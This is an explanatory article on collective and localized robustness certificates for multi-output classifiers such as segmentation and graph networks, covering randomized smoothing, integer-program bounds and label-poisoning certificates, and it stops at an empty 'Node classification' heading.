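# Collective and localized robustness certificates by Jan Schuchardt and Stephan Günnemann

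## Why many predictions from one input need a joint guarantee

A collective robustness certificate applies to a multi-output classifier, which makes many predictions from one input. It proves that at least a certain number of those predictions will stay the same however an attacker alters the input within a fixed limit. Multi-output classifiers are common. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel of a photograph. An image from Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes, has 1024 by 2048 pixels and therefore gets about two million labels. In node classification, the input is a graph, such as a few thousand scientific papers linked by citations, and the model assigns each paper to a subject area. Named-entity recognition marks which words in a document name people or places.

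All of these models can fail under adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the input chosen to alter the output. Many proposed defences are empirical: someone trains a model to resist known attacks and then tests whether it does. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, pointed out that such a test only shows that one particular attack failed, and that stronger attacks later broke many of these defences. *AGNNCert* (2025) describes the same pattern for models that work on graphs. A robustness certificate instead proves that no perturbation of a given input within a stated limit changes the prediction. Most certificates are one-sided, so when the proof fails, the prediction may be fragile or the proof technique may just be too weak.

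Jan Schuchardt, now a research scientist at the bank Morgan Stanley, finished a doctorate in 2026 in Stephan Günnemann's group at the Technical University of Munich. The group studies the reliability of machine learning and data whose parts depend on one another. Three of their papers are relevant here. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) covers neural networks for graphs. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) covers models with known symmetries. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022; presented at the ICLR conference in 2023) covers models in which every prediction may depend on the whole input.

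This is structured prediction only in the limited sense that the output is a vector of labels that share an input. The certificates don't model any joint structure in the output, such as neighbouring pixels tending to agree or certain labels never occurring together. A guarantee that 900 of 1,000 labels will stay unchanged under attack also doesn't specify which 900, and different attacks may change different labels.

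### One label under noise

Collective certificates are built from certificates for single predictions, called base certificates, which usually come from randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing builds a second model from the original and certifies the second model, not the original.

Take any classifier *g*, the base classifier. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input *x*, and let *g* label the noisy copy. Over all possible draws of the noise, some label *y* comes up most often; write *q* for its probability. The smoothed classifier *f* returns this majority label *y*. Cohen and colleagues proved that when *q* exceeds one half, *f* goes on returning *y* for every perturbed input whose Euclidean distance from *x* is smaller than

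$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and *q* = 0.841, Φ⁻¹(*q*) is about 1 and the radius is about 0.5. If *g* were steadier under the noise and *q* rose to 0.977, Φ⁻¹(*q*) would be about 2 and the radius would double to about 1.

The proof is based on the worst case for *g*. Shifting the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ. Among all classifiers that give *y* with probability *q* on the old cloud, the one that gives *y* least often on the new cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability of *y* falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves a probability of Φ(1 − 0.6), about 0.66, still a clear majority.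 At length 0.5 the probability is exactly half, so the guarantee covers only shorter perturbations.

The same argument shows that if we know only *q* about *g*, the provably safe region is exactly the ball of radius *R* around *x*. For any perturbation longer than *R*, there is a base classifier with the same *q* for which that perturbation changes the prediction.

Since the theorem assumes nothing about *g*, it applies to networks far too large for methods that trace a perturbation through the layers. Smoothing lowers accuracy, however. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, the smoothed model of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.25 was correct on 67% of images, and both correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 1.0, it could certify much larger radii but was correct on only 44% of images. A perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel over the full range of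 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

### From one label to two million

Nobody can compute *q* exactly for a deep network, because that would mean integrating the network's output over all possible noise. Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the majority label, then 100,000 fresh ones to count how often that label appears. From the count they computed a lower confidence bound on *q* (the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for yes-or-no counts), and from that bound they computed the radius. If 84.1% of 100,000 copies get the majority label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.837 and the radius in the example shrinks from 0.50 to 0.49. With 1,000 copies it shrinks to about 0.42. If the lower bound does not exceed one half, the smoothed model abstains.

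A sampled certificate can be wrong with some small probability α, and these probabilities add up over many predictions. If each of 1,000 labels has its own certificate at 99% confidence, up to ten of those certificates could be false on average, so we could have little confidence that all 1,000 hold together. The standard solution is Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests *N*, so that each certificate must hold with probability 1 − α/*N*. The chance that any of them is false is then at most α, whether or not the errors are independent. Because independence isn't required, a segmentation model can label all pixels of the same noisy image in one pass and reuse that image for every pixel's count.

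In their 2021 experiments, Schuchardt and colleagues took a million samples for each estimate and set every interval to confidence 1 − 0.01/*N*, where *N* is the number of predictions. This gives 99% confidence that all the certificates hold at once. For Citeseer, a citation graph with 2,110 nodes, the error probability for each node is about five in a million. For a Cityscapes image, it would be about five in a billion for each pixel.

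Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) wrote in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* that the plain version of this joint guarantee takes a prohibitive amount of computation for large *N*, since borderline pixels need many more samples before the model can stop abstaining on them. Stable pixels are less affected, because when all *n* noisy copies agree, the lower bound on *q* is the *n*-th root of the permitted error, so the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of *N*. With 10,000 unanimous samples, the largest certifiable radius falls from about 3.3σ for a single label to about 2.9σ for each of two million labels.

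Holm correction recovers part of the loss. It sorts the tests by strength of evidence, tests the strongest at α/*N*, the next at α/(*N* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. The overall error stays below α, and Holm never certifies less than Bonferroni. The 2023 paper by Schuchardt and colleagues uses Holm for image segmentation and keeps Bonferroni for its own certificates on graphs, again at 99% overall confidence. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) still uses Bonferroni, testing each pixel at α/*N*.

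Smoothing can also treat the complete label map as a single class. Fischer and colleagues tried this on synthetic data with 100 outputs, and it failed almost as soon as the base model made any errors. If the noise changes even one pixel's label, the whole map counts as a different class, so no map reaches a majority. Their method, SegCertify, instead certifies each pixel separately and abstains wherever the majority label's probability does not clearly exceed a threshold. On 100 Cityscapes images, it labelled 88% of pixels correctly with a guarantee at radius 0.17 and abstained on 11%. The undefended network labelled 97% correctly, with no guarantee.

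### One attacker, one input

That result counts each prediction separately, but the radius of 0.17 is a budget for the whole image. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by about 43 of 255 steps uses up this budget. A pixel-by-pixel count lets the attacker start again from the original image, with the full budget, for each of the two million pixels. A real attacker can't do this, because all the predictions are made from the same altered image.

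To make this precise, let *f* map an input *x* to labels y₁, y₂ and so on, with yₙ = fₙ(x). The attacker may submit any *x*′ from the set B of inputs within distance ε of *x*, where ε is the adversarial budget, and wants to change as many labels as possible in a target set T. The number of labels that survive the best attack is

$$\min_{x' \in B}\ \sum_{n \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f_n(x') = y_n\big],$$

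where the bracket counts 1 if the label is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The minimum stands outside the sum: the attacker picks one *x*′, and all labels face it. The user chooses T. If T holds only the labels that were correct to begin with, the result divided by the number of all labels is the certified accuracy, the share of predictions that are both right and provably stable.

Finding this minimum is out of reach for a neural network, so one bounds it from below with base certificates. Let Hₙ be the set of inputs for which the base certificate guarantees label *n*. Then

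$$\min_{x' \in B} \sum_{n \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f_n(x') = y_n\big] \;\ge\; \min_{x' \in B} \sum_{n \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[x' \in H_n\big] \;\ge\; \sum_{n \in T} \min_{x' \in B} \mathbf{1}\big[x' \in H_n\big].$$

The middle expression is a collective certificate, which uses one input for all predictions. The last one has the minimum inside the sum, so each prediction gets its own worst input. Schuchardt and colleagues call it the naïve collective certificate. Computing it means certifying each prediction separately and counting the successes, as SegCertify does. According to the 2021 paper, this was the best that earlier certificates for node classification could do.

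The naïve count is valid because it assumes a stronger attacker than the real one, who could use a different input against each label. A real attacker must submit a single input *x*′, and each label does at least as well against *x*′ as against the input designed to break that label. The sum of the separate minima therefore cannot exceed the minimum of the sum. Unlike the collective bound, the naïve count also shows exactly which labels are safe.

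Naïvely counting the predictions that are certified individually can still be very pessimistic. Suppose an input has 100 regions with one prediction each, changing a prediction requires altering four bits in its region, and an attacker can alter five bits in total. The attacker can change any single prediction, so the naïve count certifies none of them. But five bits are only enough to change one prediction, so the other 99 survive any attack. The 2021 paper also describes attacks that conflict no matter how many changes the attacker can make. Changing the predictions for one group of nodes may require inserting an edge into the graph, while changing those for another group requires the same edge to be absent.

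Moving the minimum outside the sum does not improve the bound for the most common base certificates, as the 2023 paper shows. Suppose every Hₙ is a ball around *x* with radius rₙ, which is what smoothing with equal noise everywhere provides. Take five predictions with radii 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and a budget of 0.5. The naïve count is three. The collective bound, which requires the attacker to choose a single input for all five predictions, is also three, because any *x*′ at distance 0.5 lies outside the first two balls and inside the other three. In general, both bounds equal the number of predictions in T whose radius exceeds ε, because one perturbation that uses the full budget leaves all the smaller balls at once and the attacker never has to choose between targets.

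The real model may be more robust than this. For example, the first prediction might flip only when the input moves in one direction and the second only when it moves in the opposite direction, so that no single input changes both. A ball doesn't capture this because it describes only how far the input moves, not in which direction. Cohen and colleagues proved that nothing stronger than the ball can be concluded from *q* alone, so no way of combining such certificates can recover the missing information.

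A gain therefore requires knowing which parts of the input matter to which prediction. The 2021 paper gets this information from the architecture, since a graph network of limited depth labels each node from a bounded neighbourhood. The 2023 paper builds it into the noise by adding less to the parts of the input that a prediction relies on and more elsewhere.

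## The 2021 certificate for graph neural networks

A graph neural network computes its labels in rounds called layers. In each layer, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, so in a two-layer network a node's label depends only on nodes at most two steps away. For most nodes this is a small part of the graph. In Citeseer, a paper has about 3.5 neighbours on average. The part of the input that can influence a prediction is its receptive field, and a model is strictly local if all its predictions have limited receptive fields. The 2021 certificate of Schuchardt and colleagues relies on strict locality.

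### One budget for the whole graph

In a citation graph, a node's attributes usually record the words that occur in a paper. If an attacker can change only attributes, the receptive field of node *n* can be written as a vector ψ⁽ⁿ⁾ with one entry for every node in the graph. The entry for node *m* is 1 if the attributes of *m* can influence the label of *n*, and 0 if they can't. If the attacker can also alter edges, a second array records in the same way whether an edge between each pair of nodes can influence the label of *n*.

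Suppose a base certificate guarantees the label of *n* against up to three changes to the graph. Schuchardt and colleagues prove a lemma that extends this guarantee to attacks with any number of changes, as long as no more than three fall inside the receptive field of *n*. Undoing the changes outside the field doesn't affect the label of *n*, because nothing outside the field influences it. The remaining attack has at most three changes, so the base certificate covers it.

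The collective certificate therefore needs only p⁽ⁿ⁾ from each base certificate, which is the smallest number of changes that the base certificate does not cover (four in the example). The base certificate can come from any method. For example, Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, bound the outputs of the original network with linear inequalities, without smoothing, and can use the 2021 method as a final step to get a collective guarantee.

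One number can't describe where the base certificate fails if the attacker can mix several kinds of change, such as deleting attributes and deleting edges. The certificate might fail at four attribute deletions, at two attribute deletions plus one edge deletion, or at two edge deletions. It also fails at any combination that contains one of these, so only these minimal combinations need to be stored. They form a Pareto front, meaning that none of them contains another.

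With a single kind of change and an adversarial budget of *r* changes, the collective certificate is the solution of an integer program:

$$\min_{b,\,t}\ \sum_{n\in T} t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_m \psi^{(n)}_m\, b_m \ \ge\ p^{(n)}(1-t_n)\ \text{ for all } n \in T, \qquad \sum_m b_m \le r.$$

Here *b*ₘ is the number of changes at node *m*, and *t*ₙ is 1 if the label of *n* stays the same and 0 if it may change. To set *t*ₙ to 0, the attacker must make at least p⁽ⁿ⁾ changes in the receptive field of *n*. The constraints for all labels use the same numbers *b*ₘ because all predictions share one input. If the attacker can make several kinds of change, the program also has yes-or-no variables for the points on each Pareto front.

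Suppose three nodes have receptive fields that don't overlap, with p = 2 for each and a budget of 3. The attacker can make enough changes to attack any one of them, so the naïve count is 0. The integer program guarantees two labels, because attacking one label uses two changes and the one left isn't enough to attack another. But if all three fields share a node, two changes at that node count towards every field, and none of the labels keeps its guarantee.

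Shared nodes are valuable to an attacker, so limiting the changes at each one can help. The program accepts a cap on changes per node and a cap on the number of nodes the attacker controls. Suppose the three fields overlap only at the shared node and the attacker may make one change per node. One change at the shared node brings all three labels within one change of failure. The attacker's other two changes can then make two of the labels fail, but not the third.

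### The relaxed program and the tightness theorem

Integer programs can take exponentially long to solve, so Schuchardt and colleagues also use a linear relaxation, in which the variables may take fractional values. This gives the attacker more options and removes none. The minimum can only go down, which means that the result is still a valid lower bound. In the example with separate fields, the attacker can now break one label and half of another, and the bound drops from 2 to 1.5. (Nothing is lost in this case, because the number of surviving labels is a whole number and 1.5 can be rounded up.)

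The loss can be much larger when fields overlap. Suppose the fields of 100 labels with p = 2 share a node and the attacker has a budget of one. No label can break, so the naïve count and the integer program both give 100. In the relaxation, one change at the shared node counts as half a break for every label, so the bound is 50. The relaxed collective certificate can therefore be weaker than the naïve count, but both are valid lower bounds on the same quantity, so one can compute both and keep the larger.

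Where Schuchardt and colleagues measured both, the relaxed bound was at most 4.3 percentage points below the exact one, and the two bounds differed only at small budgets. Solving the exact program took up to 94 hours, and the main experiments all use the relaxation.

There is also a theorem about how good the unrelaxed program is when the base certificates come from sparsity-aware smoothing. This method, from *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020), adds noise to binary inputs, turning zeros into ones with one probability and ones into zeros with another. Graphs need separate probabilities because nearly all possible edges are absent. Citeseer has 3,668 edges and about 2.2 million pairs of nodes without an edge, so flipping every pair with a probability of 1% would add about 22,000 random edges.

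For this kind of smoothing, the integer program is tight. There is always a model with the same receptive fields and the same label probabilities under noise for which a permitted attack changes as many labels as the program allows, so nobody can prove a better bound from the same information. The theorem does not cover the relaxed program, so it doesn't apply directly to the bounds in the main experiments.

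### What the experiments measured

Schuchardt and colleagues tested two-layer models on the citation graphs Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed, and on graphs made from the text collections Reuters and WebKB. They averaged the results over five random splits into training and test nodes. The naïve count and the collective certificate used the same models and base certificates, so any difference in their results comes from how they combine the base certificates.

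On Cora-ML, the collective certificate proves that at least half of the nodes keep their labels under any attack that deletes up to 39 attributes. The naïve count proves this only for up to 6 deletions. This is a large improvement, but the limit of 39 applies to the whole graph, and deleting 39 words across 2,810 papers is still a light attack.

The best-known result is for Citeseer, where the average certifiable radius for attribute deletions rose from 7.18 to 351.73. For attribute additions, with another base certificate that bounds the network's outputs without sampling, it rose from 17.12 to 971.36. The slides that Schuchardt and colleagues presented at the conference describe the certificate as "orders of magnitudes" stronger. These averages are easy to misread, however. The formula is

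$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_r r\,\omega(r)}{\sum_r \omega(r)},$$

where ω(r) is the certified ratio, the share of nodes with a guarantee at budget *r*. This is an average of budgets, weighted by the certified ratio, and not the average number of changes that a node can withstand. If all nodes have a guarantee up to *r* = 10 and none beyond, the formula gives 5, although every node withstands 10 changes.

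The formula also gives a lot of weight to a few very robust nodes. Suppose that 5% of the nodes in this example keep their guarantee up to *r* = 1,000. The average rises from 5 to about 415, although the other 95% are no safer than before. A plain mean over nodes would rise from 10 to 59.5. Collective certificates are likely to produce such long tails, because an attacker needs separate changes for each remote part of the graph, and reaching the last few labels takes many changes. The comparison of 39 with 6 deletions is a better guide to the robustness of a typical share of the nodes.

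The certified ratio also measures stability, not correctness. A model that gives every node the same label has a certified ratio of 100% at any budget. Heavy smoothing can push a real model in this direction. In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) certified a smoothed model on Citeseer against the insertion of up to 20 edges. Every correct label was provably stable, but only 14.7% of labels were correct, which is worse than random guessing among the six classes.

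### When the attacker can add edges

The lemma applies only if the receptive field is valid for every graph the attacker could produce. Deleting edges doesn't affect this, because it can only shrink a field. But a new edge can connect a node to any other node and bring that node's neighbours within reach. The field then has to include every node that a permitted edge could bring in, which is usually the whole graph. In that case, all entries of ψ⁽ⁿ⁾ become 1, every change counts towards every label, and the integer program gives the same answer as the naïve count. Smoothing noise that adds edges causes the same problem, because the smoothed model averages over graphs in which any two nodes may be neighbours.

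This is the main limitation of the 2021 certificate, and it matters in practice because most attacks on graph networks add edges more often than they delete them. *AuditVotes*, published at a security conference in November 2026, improves smoothing against such attacks by removing suspicious edges from the noisy graphs and ignoring low-confidence votes. On Citeseer, this raised the share of labels that were both correct and certified from 14.7% to 72.6%, but *AuditVotes* still certifies each node separately.

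Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, developed a collective certificate for one important kind of edge addition, where the attacker inserts fake nodes with arbitrary attributes and a limited number of edges each. The researchers make the new edges the unknowns of the optimisation problem instead of fixing the receptive fields in advance.

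The method smooths the model by randomly deleting edges and nodes, which may cut every path from the fake nodes to a given target. Lai and colleagues pessimistically assume that a single message from a fake node is enough to change the label in a noisy copy. The smoothed label is then safe if the probability that any message arrives is less than half the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels. If the noise deletes 90% of edges and 80% of nodes, a message has a 2% chance of arriving along a direct link and a 0.04% chance along a two-step path. The attacker has only a limited number of such links to distribute among all the targets.

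Fake nodes can also link to each other, which puts products of unknowns into the program. Lai and colleagues relaxed the program to a linear one that takes about a minute to solve. They tested it on 100 randomly chosen Citeseer nodes that the model classified correctly, and repeated this five times. With 140 fake nodes of up to four edges each, certifying node by node gave no guarantees, while the collective certificate covered 81.2% of the targets. With only 20 fake nodes, node-by-node certification did better, covering all targets compared with 97.0% for the collective certificate.

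The relaxation is at least partly responsible for this. For attacks with up to 12 fake nodes, Lai and colleagues could also solve the exact program. Its certified ratio stayed nearly constant, while the relaxed bound fell by about 5%. They recommend combining the two certificates, which adds little computation because both use the same noisy samples.

### One poisoned training set

Poisoning attacks alter the training data instead of the input at test time. The collective view fits them especially well because developers usually train a model once and then use it for many predictions. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues calculated how many test predictions an attacker can change by flipping a given share of the training labels.

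Certifying robustness to flipped labels is difficult because each set of flipped labels leads to a different trained model. With a suitable loss function, training an infinitely wide network is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a classifier whose solution satisfies a simple set of optimality conditions. Sabanayagam and colleagues wrote these conditions as constraints of an integer program, so that a single optimisation covers both the attack and the training. This gives the exact number of predictions that the worst attack changes, without using receptive fields or base certificates. For networks of large but finite width, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

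Their experiments were small. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, they trained on 20 labelled nodes and computed the collective certificate for 50 random test nodes. When the attacker could flip four of the 20 training labels, node-by-node certification gave no guarantees, while the collective certificate covered more than 40% of the test nodes for every graph network they compared. Because both certificates are exact, these results mean that each test node has some set of four flips that changes its prediction, but on average no single set changes as many as 60% of the predictions.

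Sabanayagam and colleagues also found that robustness levels off as the attack gets stronger, though they don't know why. For a simplified graph convolutional network, the certified ratio fell by 25.6 percentage points when the share of flipped labels rose from 5% to 10%, but by only 0.8 points between 20% and 25%. The choice of certificate can also change which model looks best. At 10% flipped labels, the simplified network was the most robust collectively, while another architecture, APPNP, was the most robust node by node.

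Later work has made poisoning certificates more scalable, but mostly for one prediction at a time. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that, under certain conditions, the exact certificate for infinitely wide networks can be computed in polynomial time. This made the certificate practical for standard image datasets, whereas the 2024 method could handle at most 100 to 200 training labels.

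Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, certify ordinary graph networks by splitting the training labels or edges into many groups, training one network on each group, and combining the networks' predictions by vote. Flipping one label, or adding or deleting one edge, affects only one network. Splitting alone leaves too little data in each group. With 80 groups of labels on Cora-ML, accuracy was about 40%, compared with 79% for a single network. Adding predicted labels to each group before the final training raised it to around 80%.

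They count guarantees node by node, which again lets the attacker corrupt different voters for different nodes. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a collective certificate for the same kind of voting scheme, in which the attacker has a single poisoning budget for a whole group of test points. The certificate was developed for language models, but its argument only involves the vote counts, so it should also work for graphs.

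## Localized randomized smoothing for models that use the whole input

The 2021 certificate is no better than the naïve count when every prediction can depend on the whole input. Fischer and colleagues noted in 2021 that the certificate could in principle cover segmentation models, but that modern ones commonly rely on information from the whole image. Even so, a pixel's label may depend mostly on the pixels around it. Schuchardt and colleagues call a model softly local if each prediction can use the whole input but relies mostly on some parts of it. Deep graph networks can also be softly local because linked papers tend to share a subject, so a paper's neighbours are the best guide to its label. Schuchardt and colleagues' 2023 method, localized randomized smoothing, uses soft locality to compute a collective certificate.

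### Different noise for different outputs

Ordinary randomized smoothing uses isotropic noise, which is equally strong everywhere. Strong noise allows larger certified radii but hides details the model needs. Localized smoothing uses anisotropic noise, whose strength varies across the input, with a separate noise distribution for each group of outputs.

For images, Schuchardt and colleagues divide the input into a grid. To label the pixels in the top-left cell, they make many noisy copies of the image, with weak noise in that cell and stronger noise further away. They run the model on every copy, take the majority label for each pixel, and keep only the labels in the top-left cell. They repeat this for every cell and combine the labels to cover the whole image.

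The noise rises linearly with distance on the grid. On a grid of three rows and five columns, with noise settings of 0.15 and 1.0, the standard deviation σ is 0.15 in a pixel's own cell, 0.32 in the adjacent cells and 0.83 four columns away.

The guarantee for each label now depends on where the attacker makes changes. Every base certificate takes the form of one inequality, and the label is safe as long as it holds:

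$$\sum_d w_d\,|x'_d - x_d|^p < \eta.$$

The sum runs over all input values, such as the colour values of an image. The weight w_d measures how sensitive the label is to changes in value *d*, and η is the total weighted change that the label can withstand. The exponent *p* is 2 for Euclidean distance. For Gaussian noise, w_d = 1/σ_d² and η = (Φ⁻¹(*q*))², where *q* is again the probability of the majority label under the noise. The certified region is the usual ball around *x* if σ is the same everywhere, and otherwise an ellipsoid that extends further in the directions with more noise. In the grid example, a change in a pixel's own cell counts about 31 times as much as an equal change four columns away.

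To combine the certificates, let b_d = |x′_d − x_d|^p be the part of the budget that the attacker spends on input value *d*. The collective certificate is the solution of

$$\min_{b,\,t}\ \sum_{n\in T} t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_d w^{(n)}_d\, b_d \ \ge\ \eta^{(n)}(1-t_n)\ \text{ for all } n \in T, \qquad \sum_d b_d \le \varepsilon^p.$$

This is the 2021 program with graded weights in place of the yes-or-no receptive fields.

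Suppose an input has two regions and one output for each. The noise has σ = 0.5 in an output's own region and σ = 1.0 in the other, so the weights are 4 and 1, and η = 1 for both outputs. The smallest perturbation that breaks one guarantee has a squared length of 0.25, all in that output's own region, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. Its length is √0.25 = 0.5. The smallest perturbation that breaks both guarantees has a squared length of 0.2 in each region, since 4 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 1. The total is 0.4, which gives a length of about 0.63. An attacker limited to perturbations of some length between 0.5 and 0.63 can break either guarantee but not both, so the naïve count is 0 and the collective bound is 1.

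If the noise had σ = 0.5 everywhere and η were still 1, a single perturbation of length 0.5 would break both guarantees. The gain comes from the extra noise in the far region. If this noise made the model much less consistent, *q* and therefore η would fall and the gain would be lost, so the method needs soft locality.

### Keeping the program small

A Cityscapes image at half its original height and width has 524,288 pixels with three colour values each, so its program would have about 2.1 million variables. Schuchardt and colleagues use the grid to reduce this number. All input values in a cell have the same noise and hence the same weight, so the program only needs the total budget the attacker uses in each cell. The labels in a cell differ only in η. Rounding each η down to one of a fixed number of values, or bins, lets all labels in a bin share one variable. The bound stays valid because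 rounding down can only weaken the guarantee. With a 4 × 6 grid and 2,048 bins per cell, about 49,000 variables remain.

All the reported results also use a linear relaxation, as in the main 2021 experiments. To limit how much this weakens the bound, Schuchardt and colleagues set aside every label that is safe on its own and solve the relaxed program only for the rest. In the example with two regions, the relaxed program alone would give a bound of 0.8 at a budget of 0.49, which rounds up to 1. Both labels are individually safe at that budget, so setting them aside gives the correct answer of 2.

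Solving the program took 2.8 seconds on average for Cityscapes, while running the model on 153,600 noisy copies of an image took 1,204 seconds. Localized smoothing makes this sampling harder because each of the 24 cells needs its own noisy copies, which leaves each label with only a twenty-fourth of a fixed total.

### Base certificates for binary data

In a citation graph, the attributes are zeros and ones, and the noise flips them at random. Earlier certificates for this kind of noise can handle flip probabilities that vary across the graph, but their running time grows exponentially with the number of distinct probabilities. Schuchardt and colleagues developed a faster alternative called variance-constrained certification.

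It averages the model's scores for each class, which add up to 1, instead of counting votes for labels. Let μ be the average score of the predicted label under the noise and ζ the variance of that score. A perturbation of the input changes the distribution of the noisy copies. The number ρ measures how much, and equals 1 if nothing changes. The average score at the perturbed input is then at least μ − √(ζ(ρ − 1)). If this is more than one half, no other label can overtake the predicted one, so the label is safe whenever

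$$\rho < 1 + \frac{(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}{\zeta}.$$

The theorem in the main text omits the square, but the proof and the sampling procedure in the appendix include it. Without the square, the guarantee would be too strong, because μ − ½ is less than 1.

Each bit that the attacker changes multiplies ρ by a factor that depends only on the flip probability θ of that bit. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the required inequality with

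$$w_d = \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\theta_d(1-\theta_d)} - 3\right), \qquad \eta = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{(\mu-\tfrac12)^2}{\zeta}\right).$$

Suppose μ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.01, so η is about 2.83. A bit with a flip probability of 0.2 has a weight of about 1.18, so the label can withstand two such changes. A bit with a flip probability of 0.4 has a weight of 0.15, so the label can withstand 18.

At a flip probability of 0.5 the weight is zero, because the noisy bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the attacker changed it. Schuchardt and colleagues use this to prove that the 2021 certificate is a special case of the new one. If the noise completely randomizes everything outside a label's receptive field, only changes inside the field count, and the two methods give the same optimization problem. The proof uses variance-constrained base certificates in both methods, so it doesn't cover the 2021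 results that rely on other base certificates.

The paper also gives a certificate for budgets that limit the sum of absolute changes, using uniform noise between −λ and λ and a weight of 1/λ. However, the printed threshold, η = Φ⁻¹(*q*), can't be right. At *q* = 0.99 it is 2.33, so the attacker could shift an input value by 2.3λ without breaking the guarantee. The noise ranges around the old and new values would then not overlap, and *q* gives no information about how the model behaves around the new one. The correct threshold is 2*q* − 1, which follows from a bound listed in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025). The error doesn't affect the experiments on images and graphs, which use other base certificates.

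### Measuring the trade-off

In the abstract, Schuchardt and colleagues write that localized smoothing "Pareto-dominates existing certificates on both image segmentation and node classification tasks". One method Pareto-dominates another if, for every setting of the other method, it has a setting that is both more accurate and more robust. The results support this claim only in part. The abstract on the Technical University of Munich's *localized smoothing* page makes a more cautious claim of strong guarantees "while maintaining high prediction quality".

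For images, accuracy is measured by mean intersection over union (mIOU). For each class, this is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area that either covers, and these ratios are then averaged over all classes. Robustness is measured by the average certifiable radius, the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the budget. If every label is correct and has a guarantee up to a budget of 10, this radius is 10. The 2021 formula gives 5 in the same case and also counts wrong labels, so the 2023 figures can't be compared with those Schuchardt and colleagues reported in 2021.

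Schuchardt and colleagues compared localized smoothing with two baselines on image segmentation. One was SegCertify, which certifies each pixel separately under isotropic noise. It was designed to guarantee every label on which it does not abstain, so they adapted it to count certified labels and called this version SegCertify*.

The other was center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein (2021) developed in *Center Smoothing* for outputs such as images and sets. It treats the whole output as one point and uses a chosen distance between outputs. The smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs under noise. For every permitted perturbation, more than half of the new outputs must lie within some radius *R* of the old centre. The smallest ball around half of the new outputs then overlaps this region, so the centre can move by at most 2*R*. Finding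 the exact centre takes too much computation, and the practical version guarantees only 3*R*.

If the distance is the number of labels that differ, center smoothing gives a collective certificate without a correction for testing thousands of pixels. But the factor of 3 weakens the certificate. When *R* is 10% of the labels, up to 30% may change. The certificate doesn't identify which ones, so one has to assume that the correct labels change first. A model with 80% accuracy would have a certified accuracy of only 50%.

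### Image segmentation

The main image experiments used a U-Net, a common segmentation network, on 100 photographs from the Pascal-VOC dataset. Schuchardt and colleagues first made the network strictly local by cutting each image into four parts and labelling each part while the other three were blacked out. Localized smoothing certified larger radii than SegCertify* at the same mIOU, and both methods did better than center smoothing.

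With the unmodified U-Net and a 3 × 5 grid, the result depended on how the authors counted samples. When every method had 10,240 samples per pixel, localized smoothing dominated SegCertify* among models with an mIOU above 35.3%. For example, isotropic noise with σ = 0.1 gave an mIOU of 46.3% and an average certifiable radius of 0.24. One localized setting raised the mIOU by 6.1 percentage points, with a slightly larger radius of 0.25.

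But localized smoothing needs separate samples for each of the 15 cells, so it had processed 15 times as many images as SegCertify*. When both processed the same number of images, localized smoothing lost most of its advantage and was better only for mIOU between 52.4% and 57.8% and above 60.8%. This comparison is more relevant for someone with a fixed computing budget.

The linear program itself clearly helps. For one model with noise settings of 0.15 and 1.0, naïvely counting the localized base certificates gave no guarantees beyond a budget of 0.45, three times the lowest noise level and about the most that ten thousand samples can certify at that level. Solving the linear program with the same base certificates extended the guarantees to 1.15.

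Localized smoothing did worse on Cityscapes with a DeepLabV3 network. It beat SegCertify* only for models with an mIOU below 0.21, even when it used 24 times as many noisy images. With equal numbers of images, that threshold fell to 0.11. Models this inaccurate have little practical use, so the claim of Pareto-dominance doesn't hold for this dataset.

Schuchardt and colleagues offer three possible explanations. To save computing time, they trained the Cityscapes models with isotropic noise instead of the localized noise they used for certification. Distance on the grid may also be a poor measure of which regions the network relies on. Or DeepLabV3 may be less local than U-Net, because its filters are spread out to take in more of the image. The experiments don't separate these explanations. Schuchardt and colleagues also point out that a grid with a single cell always recovers the guarantees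 of SegCertify*, but using one switches off the localized part of the method.

### Node classification

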